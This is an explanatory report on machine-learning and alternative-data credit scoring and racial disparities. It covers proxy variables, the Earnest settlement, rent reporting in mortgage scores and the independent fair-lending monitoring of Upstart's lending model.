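VantageScore and Bakker and colleagues disagree mostly because they use different race data. Albanesi and Vamossy report gains while Vamossy's dissertation reports a wider approval gap, mostly because the two studies use different baselines. The two findings on automation are also compatible, since software can remove the effects of staff discretion on a guaranteed loan and still reproduce differences in credit files when it has to predict default.

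Researchers have not settled whether machine learning helps people with thin files. Both Blattner and Nelson's study and Albanesi and Vamossy's compared a flexible model with a commercial score on credit-bureau data. The accuracy gap for minorities fell by 15% in Blattner and Nelson's and by 53% in Albanesi and Vamossy's, so the type of baseline can't explain the difference. The mixing of groups within ZIP codes can't easily explain it either, because it should shrink the gap by roughly the same proportion under both the commercial score and the flexible model.

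The studies more likely disagree because they cover different people and measure different outcomes. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, including people already in default. If people in default are more common in minority areas and the new model identifies them better than the credit score does, accuracy in those areas will rise even if the model is no more accurate for people with short, clean files.

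A shared test could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers would take people whose race is recorded and who are not in default, then compare a commercial score with a logistic model and a flexible model, both fitted to the same variables. They would report accuracy separately for people with short credit files and no missed payments.

- If only the flexible model improves on the score for those files, Albanesi and Vamossy are right about machine learning.
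- If the logistic model does just as well, the fault lies in the commercial score.
- If neither improves on it, the files contain too little information, as Blattner and Nelson argue.

Bakker and colleagues' data are almost sufficient for this test because they link credit files to census forms. But the data contain only summary records at four-year intervals, and the researchers are not allowed to reverse-engineer the commercial score.

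No test on existing files can show how people without loans would repay one, so a lender would have to run an experiment to find out. It could take thin-file applicants to whom its scorecard gives the same 12.5% risk of default, use a flexible model to divide them into groups with predicted risks of 10% and 15%, and then lend to all of them. If the groups defaulted at those two rates, rather than both at 12.5%, the flexible model would have found a difference in risk that the scorecard missed.

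To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which are the usual statistical standards, the lender would need about 700 loans in each group. About 175 of the 1,400 borrowers would default, so with loans of $1,000 the lender would lose at most $175,000 before interest, which a large lender could afford. Checking whether the model works equally well for Black and White applicants would require several times as many loans and a link to census or voter records.

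The evidence on prices is also limited. The finding that flexible models widen the racial price gap comes from one simulation of mortgages, where collateral keeps differences in rates small. None of the studies in the table compares the prices that a scorecard and a flexible model would set on unsecured loans to borrowers whose race is recorded. A lender could supply that comparison, without changing any loan offers, by pricing the same applications with both models and letting researchers link them to census records.

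## Location, schooling and bank data as stand-ins for race and income

Lenders that adopt flexible models often start using new data at the same time. Most of the studies so far compared models that used ordinary credit files, but an online lender may also consider an applicant's college, phone, bank account or rent payments. Such data can identify reliable borrowers with little in their credit files, but they can also predict default mainly by serving as stand-ins for race or family income. Which of the two they stand in for matters legally, because race is a protected trait and income is not.

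### How much of a variable's weight stands in for race

Suppose a lender asks whether applicants attended a college whose former students often default on their loans. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, who default at these rates:

| Group | Other college | High-default college |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% (80 people) | 6% (20 people) |
| B | 10% (20 people) | 11% (80 people) |

Within each group, people from high-default colleges default only 1 percentage point more often than others in the group. But if the modeler leaves out group membership, the model compares all 100 people from high-default colleges, 10% of whom default, with the other 100, 6% of whom default, and gives the college variable a weight of 4 points. When the modeler adds group membership, the weight falls to 1 point, so three quarters of the original weight stood in for group membership.

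Economists call this omitted-variable bias, because part of the effect of a missing variable ends up in the weight of one that is present. For a straight-line model the arithmetic is

b = β + γδ

where b is the weight without group membership and β is the weight with it. The difference in default between groups among people from the same kind of college is γ, and δ is the difference in group B's share between the two kinds of college. Here γ is 5 points and δ is 0.6 (80% against 20%), so b = 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

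A variable is a pure proxy if β is zero, and it predicts default only in its own right if γδ is zero. Many variables do some of both. The formula also shows that a variable can stand in for race only if race still predicts default after the model accounts for the rest of the file. Race added little accuracy in the mortgage data that Fuster and colleagues used, which limits how much triangulation could contribute to the forest's accuracy. In the personal loans that Coots and colleagues studied, adding race corrected the model's underestimate of Black borrowers' risk, so other variables could add more predictive power by standing in for race.

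The same calculation works for income. Suppose that adding family income cut the college variable's weight from 4 to 1, and that adding race afterward left it at 1. The college variable would then stand in for family income, and would affect the racial gap mainly because incomes differ by race. But race and income are correlated, so adding race first might lower the weight nearly as much.

In *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech*, an early presentation of their mortgage research, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a legal standard for stand-in variables. In their example, a lender can't observe applicants' wealth, so it uses the names of their high schools instead. The standard would allow this only if any difference in how it affected groups came entirely from differences in wealth or another basic measure of ability to repay. The variable would fail if graduates of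 a mostly Black school scored lower than graduates of a mostly White school whose families were equally wealthy. But this check requires wealth data, which the lender doesn't have.

### Averaging race out of the prediction

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose keeping a variable such as the applicant's college but removing the part of its weight that stands in for a protected trait. The modeler first fits the model with group membership included. To score an applicant, the lender ignores the person's actual group and predicts default risk twice, once as if the applicant belonged to group A and once as if to group B, then averages the two predictions according to the groups' shares of the population. If the predictions for applicants from a high-default college are 6% and 11%, and the groups are equally large, every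 applicant from that college gets 8.5%.

The next table compares this with two simpler approaches. The error is the average squared difference, in percentage points, between the prediction and the true default rate for people of the same group and kind of college.

| Method | Other college | High-default college | Gap between groups' average predictions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep college, leave out group | 6% | 10% | 2.4 points | 4.0 |
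| Average group out | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.6 points | 6.3 |
| Leave out both | 8% | 8% | 0 points | 8.0 |

In Pope and Sydnor's comparison, averaging is less accurate than the ordinary race-blind model but more accurate than dropping the college variable.

The method's drawback is that its predictions no longer match borrowers' actual default rates. A lender that borrows at 5% and recovers nothing from defaulters must charge people who attended high-default colleges 16.7% to break even, but under this method it would charge them 14.8%. It would charge everyone else 13.5%, when 11.7% would be enough. A competitor with an ordinary model could attract the overcharged customers and leave the first lender with the undercharged ones. The method would therefore work better as a rule for every lender than as one lender's policy. It would also raise the rate for the 20 people in group B who attended other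 colleges.

Fitting the model requires past borrowers' race, which most lenders outside the mortgage market would have to infer. The method is also less dependable for flexible models. Boosted trees can spread information about group membership over many correlated variables, leaving little for group membership itself to explain. When this happens, averaging out group membership removes only part of the proxy effect.

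### Why dropping one variable may change little

Suppose the lender deletes the college variable but keeps a neighborhood variable that matches it for 90% of people in each group. In the example, the neighborhood variable would get a weight of 3.2 points, and the gap between the groups' average predictions would shrink only from 2.4 to 1.5 points. Adding other variables that carry information about college would restore more of the gap.

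*Big Data and Discrimination* found, in a simulation based on real mortgage data, that restricting the variables an algorithm could use had a limited effect on disparities and could even widen the gaps in price. A gap can widen when the deleted variable was helping the disadvantaged group. For example, a record of on-time rent might distinguish reliable borrowers in a group with short credit files. Without that record, the lender would fall back on the length of the file.

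In the *Iowa Law Review*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem to grow as companies collect more data and build better models. One remedy they suggest is to require models that isolate the predictive power of uncontroversial variables, which is similar to what Pope and Sydnor propose.

Searching for proxies also requires checking combinations of variables. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, defines a proxy as a component of a model that is closely correlated with a protected trait and influences the model's output. A component can combine several variables, so the definition covers triangulation, in which variables together stand in for a trait.

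### Addresses and neighborhoods

A person's address is a strong clue to their race in the United States, but it may also predict repayment for other reasons. For example, Bakker and colleagues found that childhood surroundings affect repayment, though a current address is only a rough guide to where someone grew up.

The size of the area determines δ in the formula. A state contains people of every race, so knowing an applicant's state changes the estimated probability of race only modestly, but a single block can be almost entirely White or Black, so knowing the block can change it much more. The models that Fuster and colleagues tested used the state, whereas the likely proxy that Relman Colfax identified was small-area location. Bartlett and colleagues go further in their presentation and class geography, like ethnicity, as explicitly off limits because of the history of redlining, the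 practice of refusing loans in minority neighborhoods.

Neighborhoods also differ by income, and a lender's use of that difference can widen or narrow gaps between borrowers. Raising prices in poorer areas widens the gap between what lower-income and higher-income borrowers pay, while the separate cut-offs that Meursault and colleagues tested narrowed the gap in approvals between lower-income and better-off neighborhoods. Because income and race are correlated across American neighborhoods, either policy is likely to affect racial gaps as well, even if the lender considers only income.

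### School default rates and the Earnest settlement

The college variable in the example resembles one that Earnest, a student lender, used. The US Department of Education publishes a "cohort default rate" for each college, which is the rate at which its students default on their loans. Earnest included that rate in its model for refinancing student loans until September 2017, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that settled the state's claims against the company. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points because of the variable, and that this lowered their approval rates and worsened their loan terms.

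*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the state's July 2025 announcement, describes the company's models as artificial intelligence. But the model that used the default rate was a scorecard whose variables and weights staff had chosen by hand, so a lender can end up with a proxy without using machine learning.

A college's default rate may reflect the quality of its teaching or the earnings of its graduates, which would be relevant to repayment. It also reflects who enrolls, including how much money their families have. An applicant who wants to refinance has usually left college and has an income and a repayment record, which are more direct evidence than former classmates' defaults. The agreement doesn't include how much accuracy the variable added or how large the disparity was, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the variable's weight stood in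 for race.

The state made several other allegations:

- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.
- Until June 2023 it automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, without assessing whether they could repay.
- Until 2018 its underwriters could override the model with no written policy on when to do so, and could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm.
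- It designed a later model for new student loans partly or wholly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions, which could carry the underwriters' inconsistent choices into software.
- Its refusal notices were sometimes wrong. Staff picked reasons from a menu that at times omitted some of the educational variables, so an applicant whose college had counted against them might receive a different explanation.

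Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate and a ranking of schools. It also agreed to drop the green-card rule, test its models every year for unequal effects, give accurate reasons for refusals, and report to the state on its compliance for several years.

The annual tests may matter more than the ban on two variables. Earnest's models also used the type of degree, which the settlement does not prohibit. If degree type or another permitted variable carried much of the same information as the banned ones, the ban alone would leave much of the disparity in place, but a test of the model's results should detect that disparity.

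### Education, jobs and devices at Upstart

Upstart considered similar facts about its applicants, and its records can be used to test how much those facts add to credit scoring. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studied 770,523 personal loans that Upstart made between 2014 and early 2021. Carmichael worked for Upstart, which supplied the data under an agreement meant to protect the researchers' independence.

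Researchers compared Upstart's random forest with a "traditional" logistic model, which Upstart had developed in coordination with the CFPB. The traditional model used more than 1,400 credit-report variables, plus income and loan amount, and had an AUC of 0.60. Adding education, type of job, industry, purpose of the loan, and the device and technology used to apply raised the AUC to 0.64. Upstart's random forest reached 0.66, so two thirds of the improvement came from the new data and one third from the change of model.

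The split of the improvement between data and model depends partly on the order of the steps, since the researchers added the new data before changing the model. A flexible model restricted to credit reports might have achieved some of the improvement they attribute to the new data. Still, a benchmark with 1,400 variables is demanding. Many banks use simpler models, and one large bank's model that the researchers also examined was a grid based on credit score and debt relative to income.

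Education was the most important of the new variables. It could change the predicted default probability by as much as 4.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 22%. The device or technology could change it by about 4.7 points, and the type of employment by about 2.8.

The published version of *Invisible Primes* reports that Upstart approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would have rejected, and offered them lower rates. The main beneficiaries had thin files and low scores but a low risk of default. In the 2022 version, the applicants who lost out were older, had longer credit histories, and were less likely to have a college education or to have applied on a computer. Some of them borrowed elsewhere and did worse financially than Upstart's borrowers, which suggests that the extra data reflected real risk.

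These results are encouraging for people with short credit files, but they are weaker evidence about race. Di Maggio and colleagues measured race only by county, and found larger benefits in counties with more minority residents, renters and immigrants. Counties are far larger than ZIP codes, and the people who benefited in them could have been White graduates. Other studies found conflicting results when they used ZIP codes and recorded race, which is a reason not to treat this study as evidence of a smaller racial gap.

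Applicants whom only Upstart's model approved were better educated and less likely to be paid by the hour, which suggests that the model divides low-scoring applicants by their earning prospects. A young graduate with a salaried job and little credit history, who may have a low income now but will probably earn more later, benefits more from the model than an hourly worker with the same score. A lender could therefore approve more low-scoring people overall while widening the gap between those with professional prospects and those without.

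Loans to borrowers with advanced degrees and to salaried employees also earned a higher return than loans to other borrowers with similar credit characteristics. Upstart was therefore charging these borrowers too much for their risk, according to the profit test that Coots and colleagues applied. If so, a more accurate model would have given education and employment even more weight, which would have helped graduates but could have widened the gap for groups with fewer graduates.

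Device data most directly raise the question of whether a variable stands in for income. Di Maggio and colleagues cite Berg and co-authors (2020), who found that facts such as a customer's type of computer were important predictors of default at a German online retailer and complemented the credit bureau's information. They also cite Agarwal and co-authors (2019), who found that mobile phone and social network data could substitute for bureau scores at an Indian lender. An expensive computer is a sign of money, but it may also indicate age, occupation or habits. Applicants can also easily switch devices. If they learned that applying from a laptop led to better rates than applying from a phone, some would borrow a laptop and the variable would become less useful.

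### Bank transactions

Bank records bear more directly on whether a borrower will repay than location or schooling does, because they show deposits, bill payments and how often the account runs low. Di Maggio and colleagues cite research by Ghosh and co-authors (2021) showing that records of cashless payments help lenders screen applicants.

Such data could show whether missing information explains why US credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants with clean credit files, a question Blattner and Nelson left open. They would also show changes in income within a year, which the US tax records used by Bakker and colleagues do not.

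More accurate predictions from bank data would not necessarily narrow the gaps between borrower groups. Bank records measure income and savings directly, so they are likely to separate richer applicants from poorer ones more sharply than a credit file does. They would help a low-income applicant who keeps a small reserve and pays every bill, but hurt one whose balance reaches zero before each payday.

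Black respondents in the survey by Bakker and colleagues sent money to relatives more often than others did. A model that counted these transfers against applicants might well predict default better, because sending money away leaves less for bills. It would also lower the scores of Black applicants in particular. Much of the variable's weight would pass the test for proxies, since it would come from this direct link to default rather than from race, and an objection to it would have to be based on disparate impact.

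Other parts of a bank record have little to do with repayment. Payments to a church, a hair salon or a money-transfer service can reveal religion, race or national origin. A lender can avoid much of this by using balances and cash flow without payees' names, but would lose some accuracy if the payees also predicted default.

People who are paid in cash, spend mainly in cash or have no checking account may still lack a digital record of their transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Adopt Alternative Credit Scores* (2026). They include some of the people with the least credit history. Lenders may also be using new data less than the publicity suggests. Di Maggio and Yao (2020), cited in *Invisible Primes*, found that the average fintech lender relied mostly on the credit report.

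### Rent payments in mortgage scores

The largest recent change in American credit scoring is the use of rent payments in mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac long required a version of the FICO score now called Classic FICO. In 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer scores for future use, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Both use rent payments when a credit bureau has a record of them, along with changes in the borrower's debts over two years.

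In July 2025 the FHFA announced that lenders could choose between VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO, and in April 2026 Fannie Mae began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders (Fannie Mae, 2026). HUD, the federal housing department, said that the Federal Housing Administration would permit both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T on the loans it insures. On September 4 the head of the FHFA opened VantageScore 4.0 to every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). FICO 10T is due to follow in September 2028, when Classic FICO is to be retired (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*).

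Lenders are already using the new option. Rodriguez (2026), in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, reports company figures that put VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages at 5% in September and more than 20% in October. These figures are hard to reconcile with the share of more than 9% that Once reported for May through August.

The choice of score affects prices as well as approvals. Rodriguez reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now use the same table of score-based upfront fees for both VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO. If VantageScore 4.0 put a borrower in a band with a fee half a percentage point lower, the borrower would save $1,500 on a $300,000 loan. But a lender that saw both scores would have a reason to submit whichever produced the lower fee, so some savings could come from the choice between scores rather than from new evidence that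 the borrower is reliable.

Most renters' payments are also missing from credit bureau records. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 CFPB estimate that the bureaus were likely to receive the payments of only 1.7% to 2.3% of adults in rental housing. VantageScore (2026) cites a higher figure from a TransUnion survey of 2,006 adults, in which the share of consumers with reported rent rose from 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. The two estimates use different methods and may not cover the same population.

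Rent records are missing more often for some renters than for others. Large apartment companies are more likely than small landlords to report rent payments, because reporting costs them less per tenant and they screen more applicants. Tenants can pay a service to report for them, which favors those with spare money. Some local programs require landlords who receive housing subsidies to offer reporting, so a low-income renter in a subsidized building may get a rent record while a neighbor who rents from a private individual does not.

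Suppose a record of on-time rent raises a tenant's score by 30 points, and the bureaus have such a record for 10% of Black adults and 5% of White adults. The people with records could benefit a great deal, but the average gap between the groups, which Bakker and colleagues found to be 98 points in 2020, would shrink by only 1.5 points.

VantageScore 4.0 reaches more people mainly because it scores old credit records, not because it counts rent. According to Once, it covers about 33 million more adults than FICO's scores, and an estimated 24 million of them have dormant credit files. A new score may still not lead to a mortgage. The Congressional Research Service notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require at least three credit accounts or four other records of regular payment, and that irregular income or too little collateral can still make someone costly to assess.

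The change also doesn't settle the dispute over calibration, since Bakker and colleagues found that VantageScore 4.0 is neither calibrated nor balanced. Wider reporting of rent might reduce both errors by adding information about each person, but the study's data end in 2020 and can't show whether it has.

### Who benefits from being more visible

Whether rent and utility records help a borrower depends on what is already in their credit file. Landlords and utilities often don't report on-time payments but send unpaid debts to collectors, who may report them to a credit bureau. A tenant who missed one payment in three years could therefore have a file that shows the missed payment but none of the 35 made on time. The Congressional Research Service gives this as a reason to add the full payment history. Adding it would be especially useful for young Black adults, who often have early defaults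 on such bills.

Other people pay late but never have a bill sent to a debt collector. In *Credit Scoring and the Risk of Inclusion*, written after a congressional hearing in October 2021, the sociologist Nopper points out that a utility may tolerate late payment without cutting off service, but the delay could still count against the customer in a credit record. A family that pays the heating bill three weeks late every winter has no mark on its file today but would get one if utility payments were reported. Nopper calls this a "visibility penalty" and expects it to fall on Black, Latino and poor people, who are more likely to lack credit scores and have lower wages and savings, which makes it harder to pay on time.

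One answer is to record only on-time payments, as some rent programs encourage. This protects tenants but makes the record less informative. If tenants could stop the reporting before a month when they couldn't pay on time, a lender could not tell them from tenants who always did.

Nopper also objects to the surveillance. Black Americans have long had less privacy than others, and a person who must disclose bank or rent records to get an ordinary loan gives up privacy that someone with a conventional credit history doesn't have to. The Earnest settlement addresses one such intrusion by barring the company from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts. The companies that promote inclusion have commercial reasons to do so, since the three credit bureaus own VantageScore and sell the data that go into it. The data may still help borrowers, but this commercial interest is a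 reason to look for results from researchers with no stake in the sale.

Letting applicants choose whether to share their bank data protects them less than it seems to. Applicants with steady balances have good reason to share theirs, and as more of them do, those who decline will be riskier on average. A lender that notices this will charge them more, so someone who declined for privacy would pay the same higher rate as someone who declined to hide financial trouble.

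## The independent monitoring of Upstart's lending model, 2020-2024

Upstart's use of schooling data led to one of the few detailed public examinations of a credit model in use. In 2020 two advocacy groups warned that the data could disadvantage Black and Hispanic borrowers, and Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model and publish reports. The monitors found no single variable that acted as a proxy for race, but the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for White applicants. They also built a version with a smaller approval gap and slightly lower measured accuracy. Upstart and the monitors never agreed on whether the company should have to use such a version.

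### How the model treated early repayment and colleges

Upstart's model predicts early repayment as well as default, because a lender loses future interest when a borrower repays early. Someone who borrows $10,000 for five years at 20% pays about $5,900 in interest over the full term, but just under $1,000 if they repay after six months. As Relman Colfax explains, Upstart combines the two predictions to estimate the cash each loan will bring in. It also evaluates its models on both kinds of risk. A new version that predicts default as well as the old one can therefore still be rated worse if it predicts early repayment less accurately.

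Most of the model's variables came from ordinary credit files, but the dispute was about how it treated colleges. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by the average test scores of their incoming students, and used the tier of an applicant's school as a variable. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half of the ranking.

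Upstart dropped the test scores in 2020, before the monitors began their tests, and grouped schools by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $60,000. Upstart would then treat a minority-serving school whose graduates earn $55,000 like one of the other schools whose graduates earn $66,000, because both incomes are 10% above their group's average.

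The adjustment removes the average difference between the two types of school, but it leaves out many schools with large minority enrollments. Howard University, where about 89% of students were Black, would qualify, but New Mexico State University, where about 59% were Hispanic, would not. The adjustment also doesn't help a Black graduate of a mostly White college whose graduates have low incomes. The monitors tested the model only after these changes, so their results can't show how much the changes mattered.

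### The "Educational Redlining" report

The accusation against Upstart came from the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020). The Center, a nonprofit that works on student debt, requested quotes from Upstart's website for a fictional 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the applicant's college between requests. The applicant earned $50,000 as an analyst, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans over five years.

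| College | Annual percentage rate | Upfront fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate. The Center also found that Wells Fargo would charge a community college student $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan than a student at a four-year college. But the bank offered these students separate products with different repayment periods, so that comparison is weak evidence about a scoring model.

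Upstart objected that the Center had made 26 requests over two and a half months using the same person's credit report. The company said that both the report and the model had changed during that time, causing about half the price differences. It added that the Howard applicant got a better rate than roughly half of the 26. The Center replied that any relevant changes in the credit score fell outside the period it had used.

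Even if Upstart was right about the timing, the Howard graduate would still have paid about $1,750 more for the same loan. The quotes are therefore good evidence that an applicant's college affected the price, but weak evidence about race. The Center published figures for only three schools, and the Howard applicant ranked in the middle of the 26, which suggests that applicants from many other schools got worse quotes. Measuring a racial gap would require data on Upstart's actual applicants.

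Upstart said it had already done such tests. In *Upstart's Commitment to Fair Lending*, co-founder Paul Gu wrote that quarterly tests on millions of applicants consistently showed that data on education and employment reduced bias. Democratic senators were not persuaded, and in July 2020 they asked the CFPB to act.

### The regulator's letter and the claim of wider access

In 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter" saying it had no present intention of taking action against the company over discrimination by its model. In a second letter, the CFPB (2020) promised not to bring such a case for three years. In return, Upstart had to test the model for unequal effects, research less discriminatory versions and notify the agency before making significant changes. The letter was not an endorsement of the model or a statement that it was legal.

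The main public evidence of the model's benefits came from tests that Upstart ran under the first letter. Compared with a hypothetical traditional model, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and charged those it approved 16% less on average. The increase in approvals ranged from 23% to 29% across racial, ethnic and sex groups. The CFPB published these results in 2019 but did not check them independently.

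If the figures are right, they show wider access to credit but not a smaller gap in approval rates. For example, if the traditional model approved 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, and Upstart's model approved 27% more of each group, Upstart's rates would be 63.5% and 44.5%. The gap would grow from 15 to 19 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio would stay at 0.70.

The Center also objected that the comparison did not isolate the effect of education data. A model could approve more people because of its other variables even if the college tiers disadvantaged some groups. Comparing Upstart's model with and without the education data would settle this.

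An earlier comparison, in Upstart's 2017 application for the letter, is less convincing. In a sample of Upstart's borrowers, the average rate was 16.7% under the company's model and 23.4% under the traditional model. But everyone in the sample had accepted a loan from Upstart, so it overrepresented people who had received a good offer from the company.

In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many new variables to its model. The agency asked for more time to review them, and Upstart then asked to shorten the term of its no-action letter so it could make the changes promptly, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB (2022) ended the letter early, that June. Upstart lost its protection from enforcement but could change its model without the agency's prior review. In 2021, its partner banks had made 1.3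 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform.

### What Upstart and its critics agreed

On December 1, 2020, the day after the second letter, Upstart signed a contract with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay for the monitoring, up to $1.75 million, and to adopt the monitors' recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. The monitors' pay did not depend on their findings, and Upstart could not dismiss them without good cause. In exchange, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination or publicly criticize its no-action letter while the agreement lasted.

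Upstart promised to adopt recommendations, but the groups could not ask a court to enforce them. If Upstart refused one, the groups could end the agreement and regain their right to sue over its lending.

The contract also barred the monitors from publishing Upstart's specific results on any test. The public reports therefore omit the size of the gaps, though they describe the methods in detail and identify which thresholds the model crossed.

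Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning firm, and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Relman Colfax originally scheduled eight reports but published four, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

### Looking for variables that stand in for race

Upstart supplied the monitors with race estimates from BISG, which they applied by the proportional method. They estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth.

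To look for proxies, the monitors tried to predict borrowers' traits from Upstart's variables. They scored each attempt by F1, which combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of the group's members it identifies, and has a maximum of 1. For comparison, they assigned traits at random in proportion to each group's share of borrowers. The table combines results from the second report and Relman Colfax's third report.

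| Trait | Random assignment | Logistic model | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The variables predicted race only slightly better than random assignment, and no individual variable stood out. The monitors concluded that none was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. They did not state in advance how large an improvement would have worried them, so these conclusions rest partly on judgment. Errors in BISG also make race look harder to predict than it is.

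Age was different because many credit variables measure the passage of time. To test whether the variables that best predicted age were only proxies for it, the monitors retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without those variables. A variable that mattered only because it separated old from young would not improve accuracy within one age group. Removing the variables reduced accuracy in at least one of the groups, so they carried some information besides age. The monitors nonetheless recommended limiting how far back the model could distinguish graduation years, and Upstart agreed.

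Testing one variable at a time can miss triangulation. Suppose half of group A has both a store card and a car loan, and the other half has neither. In group B, half has only a store card and the other half has only a car loan. Half of each group has a store card and half has a car loan, so neither variable alone helps predict which group a person belongs to, but the two together identify it exactly. The monitors said they had no way to see whether Upstart's model combined variables this way internally.

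Their random forest could combine variables but predicted race no better than the logistic model, which is some evidence against strong triangulation. But a combination that identifies race for only a small share of borrowers could still affect their loans while barely changing the forest's overall score for predicting race.

### The gaps in approvals and prices

The monitors then measured the unadjusted gaps. They gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, ran the applications through Upstart's model and pricing program, and applied the limits of one large partner bank. They left out people who failed every bank's minimum requirements, so the gaps came mainly from Upstart's model rather than the banks' entry rules.

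The thresholds for a search were an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 and a standardized mean difference above 0.30. In the first quarter of 2021, Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than the comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants did better than the comparison groups. By early 2022, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than White applicants, but their ratio was above 0.90, while the ratio for Black applicants was still below it.

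Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced higher interest rates on average, but none of these gaps exceeded the limit of 0.30 standard deviations. Gaps within that limit were not necessarily trivial. If interest rates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, for example, the limit would allow a gap of 1.8 points. Upstart's Nat Hoopes later said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities", in a joint statement in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). The monitors had made a narrower finding, that the price gaps were too small to trigger a search under their rules.

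The choice of bank also affected the relative sizes of the approval and price gaps. The monitors used a bank with a high maximum interest rate, which tends to give expensive loans to applicants whom a stricter bank would refuse. With a lower maximum rate, the approval gap might have been larger and the price gap smaller.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitors agreed that such gaps were common in other credit models they had tested. Because of the gap, they had to look for a less harmful version of the model, though they did not treat the gap as proof of illegal discrimination.

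### Building a model with a smaller gap

The monitors built candidate models by dropping variables. With more than 1,500 available, they couldn't try every combination, so they used an optimization program to search for sets they could remove to narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy. They also adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, then retrained it. They used inferred race to compare the candidate models, but none of the models used race to score an applicant.

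A candidate model also could not push another group's approval ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsen a ratio already below 0.90. This rule allowed small losses. In one of the monitors' hypothetical examples, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the small loss for women could rule out the new model.

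It was harder to decide how much accuracy a candidate model could lose. The monitors first measured how precisely they could estimate the accuracy of Upstart's existing model. They divided past loans into five parts, trained the model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The five error figures differed because some sets of loans are harder to predict than others.

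The average of the five figures is an estimate, and its standard error measures how much it would typically change with another set of loans. The formula is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the error figures and n is how many there are. The monitors got a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential error measure, on which lower is better. They took the average plus or minus 10 points, which should contain about 68% of such averages, as the existing model's likely range. Any candidate whose average error fell within that range was presumptively good enough.

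The formula makes the range narrower as the number of tests grows. Upstart used at least 15 tests, which would cut the standard error to about 5 points. The monitors thought this standard error was probably too small, because repeated tests on the same loans are not independent.

Most candidates were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. The monitors focused on two, which they called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's existing model.

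| Measure | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Change in their annual return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Model 2's error was within both the 10-point and the 5-point range. The model significantly raised approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants and reduced the price gap for Black borrowers. Model 4 helped both groups more and brought every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, which implies that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 under Model 2. The monitors did not recommend Model 4 because its error was outside the 10-point range.

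The contract kept the actual approval ratios secret. Outsiders therefore know how much accuracy Model 2 lost but not how much of the approval gap it closed, so they can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

### Whether the loss of accuracy was real

The profit figures may make Model 2 look worse than it is, because the calculation treats the existing model's predictions as the truth. Suppose the existing model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default and Model 2 gives 10%. A lender that borrows at 5% and recovers nothing from defaulters would break even at an interest rate of 19.3% under the first prediction and 16.7% under the second. The calculation would count the lower rate as undercharging even if Model 2's prediction were correct.

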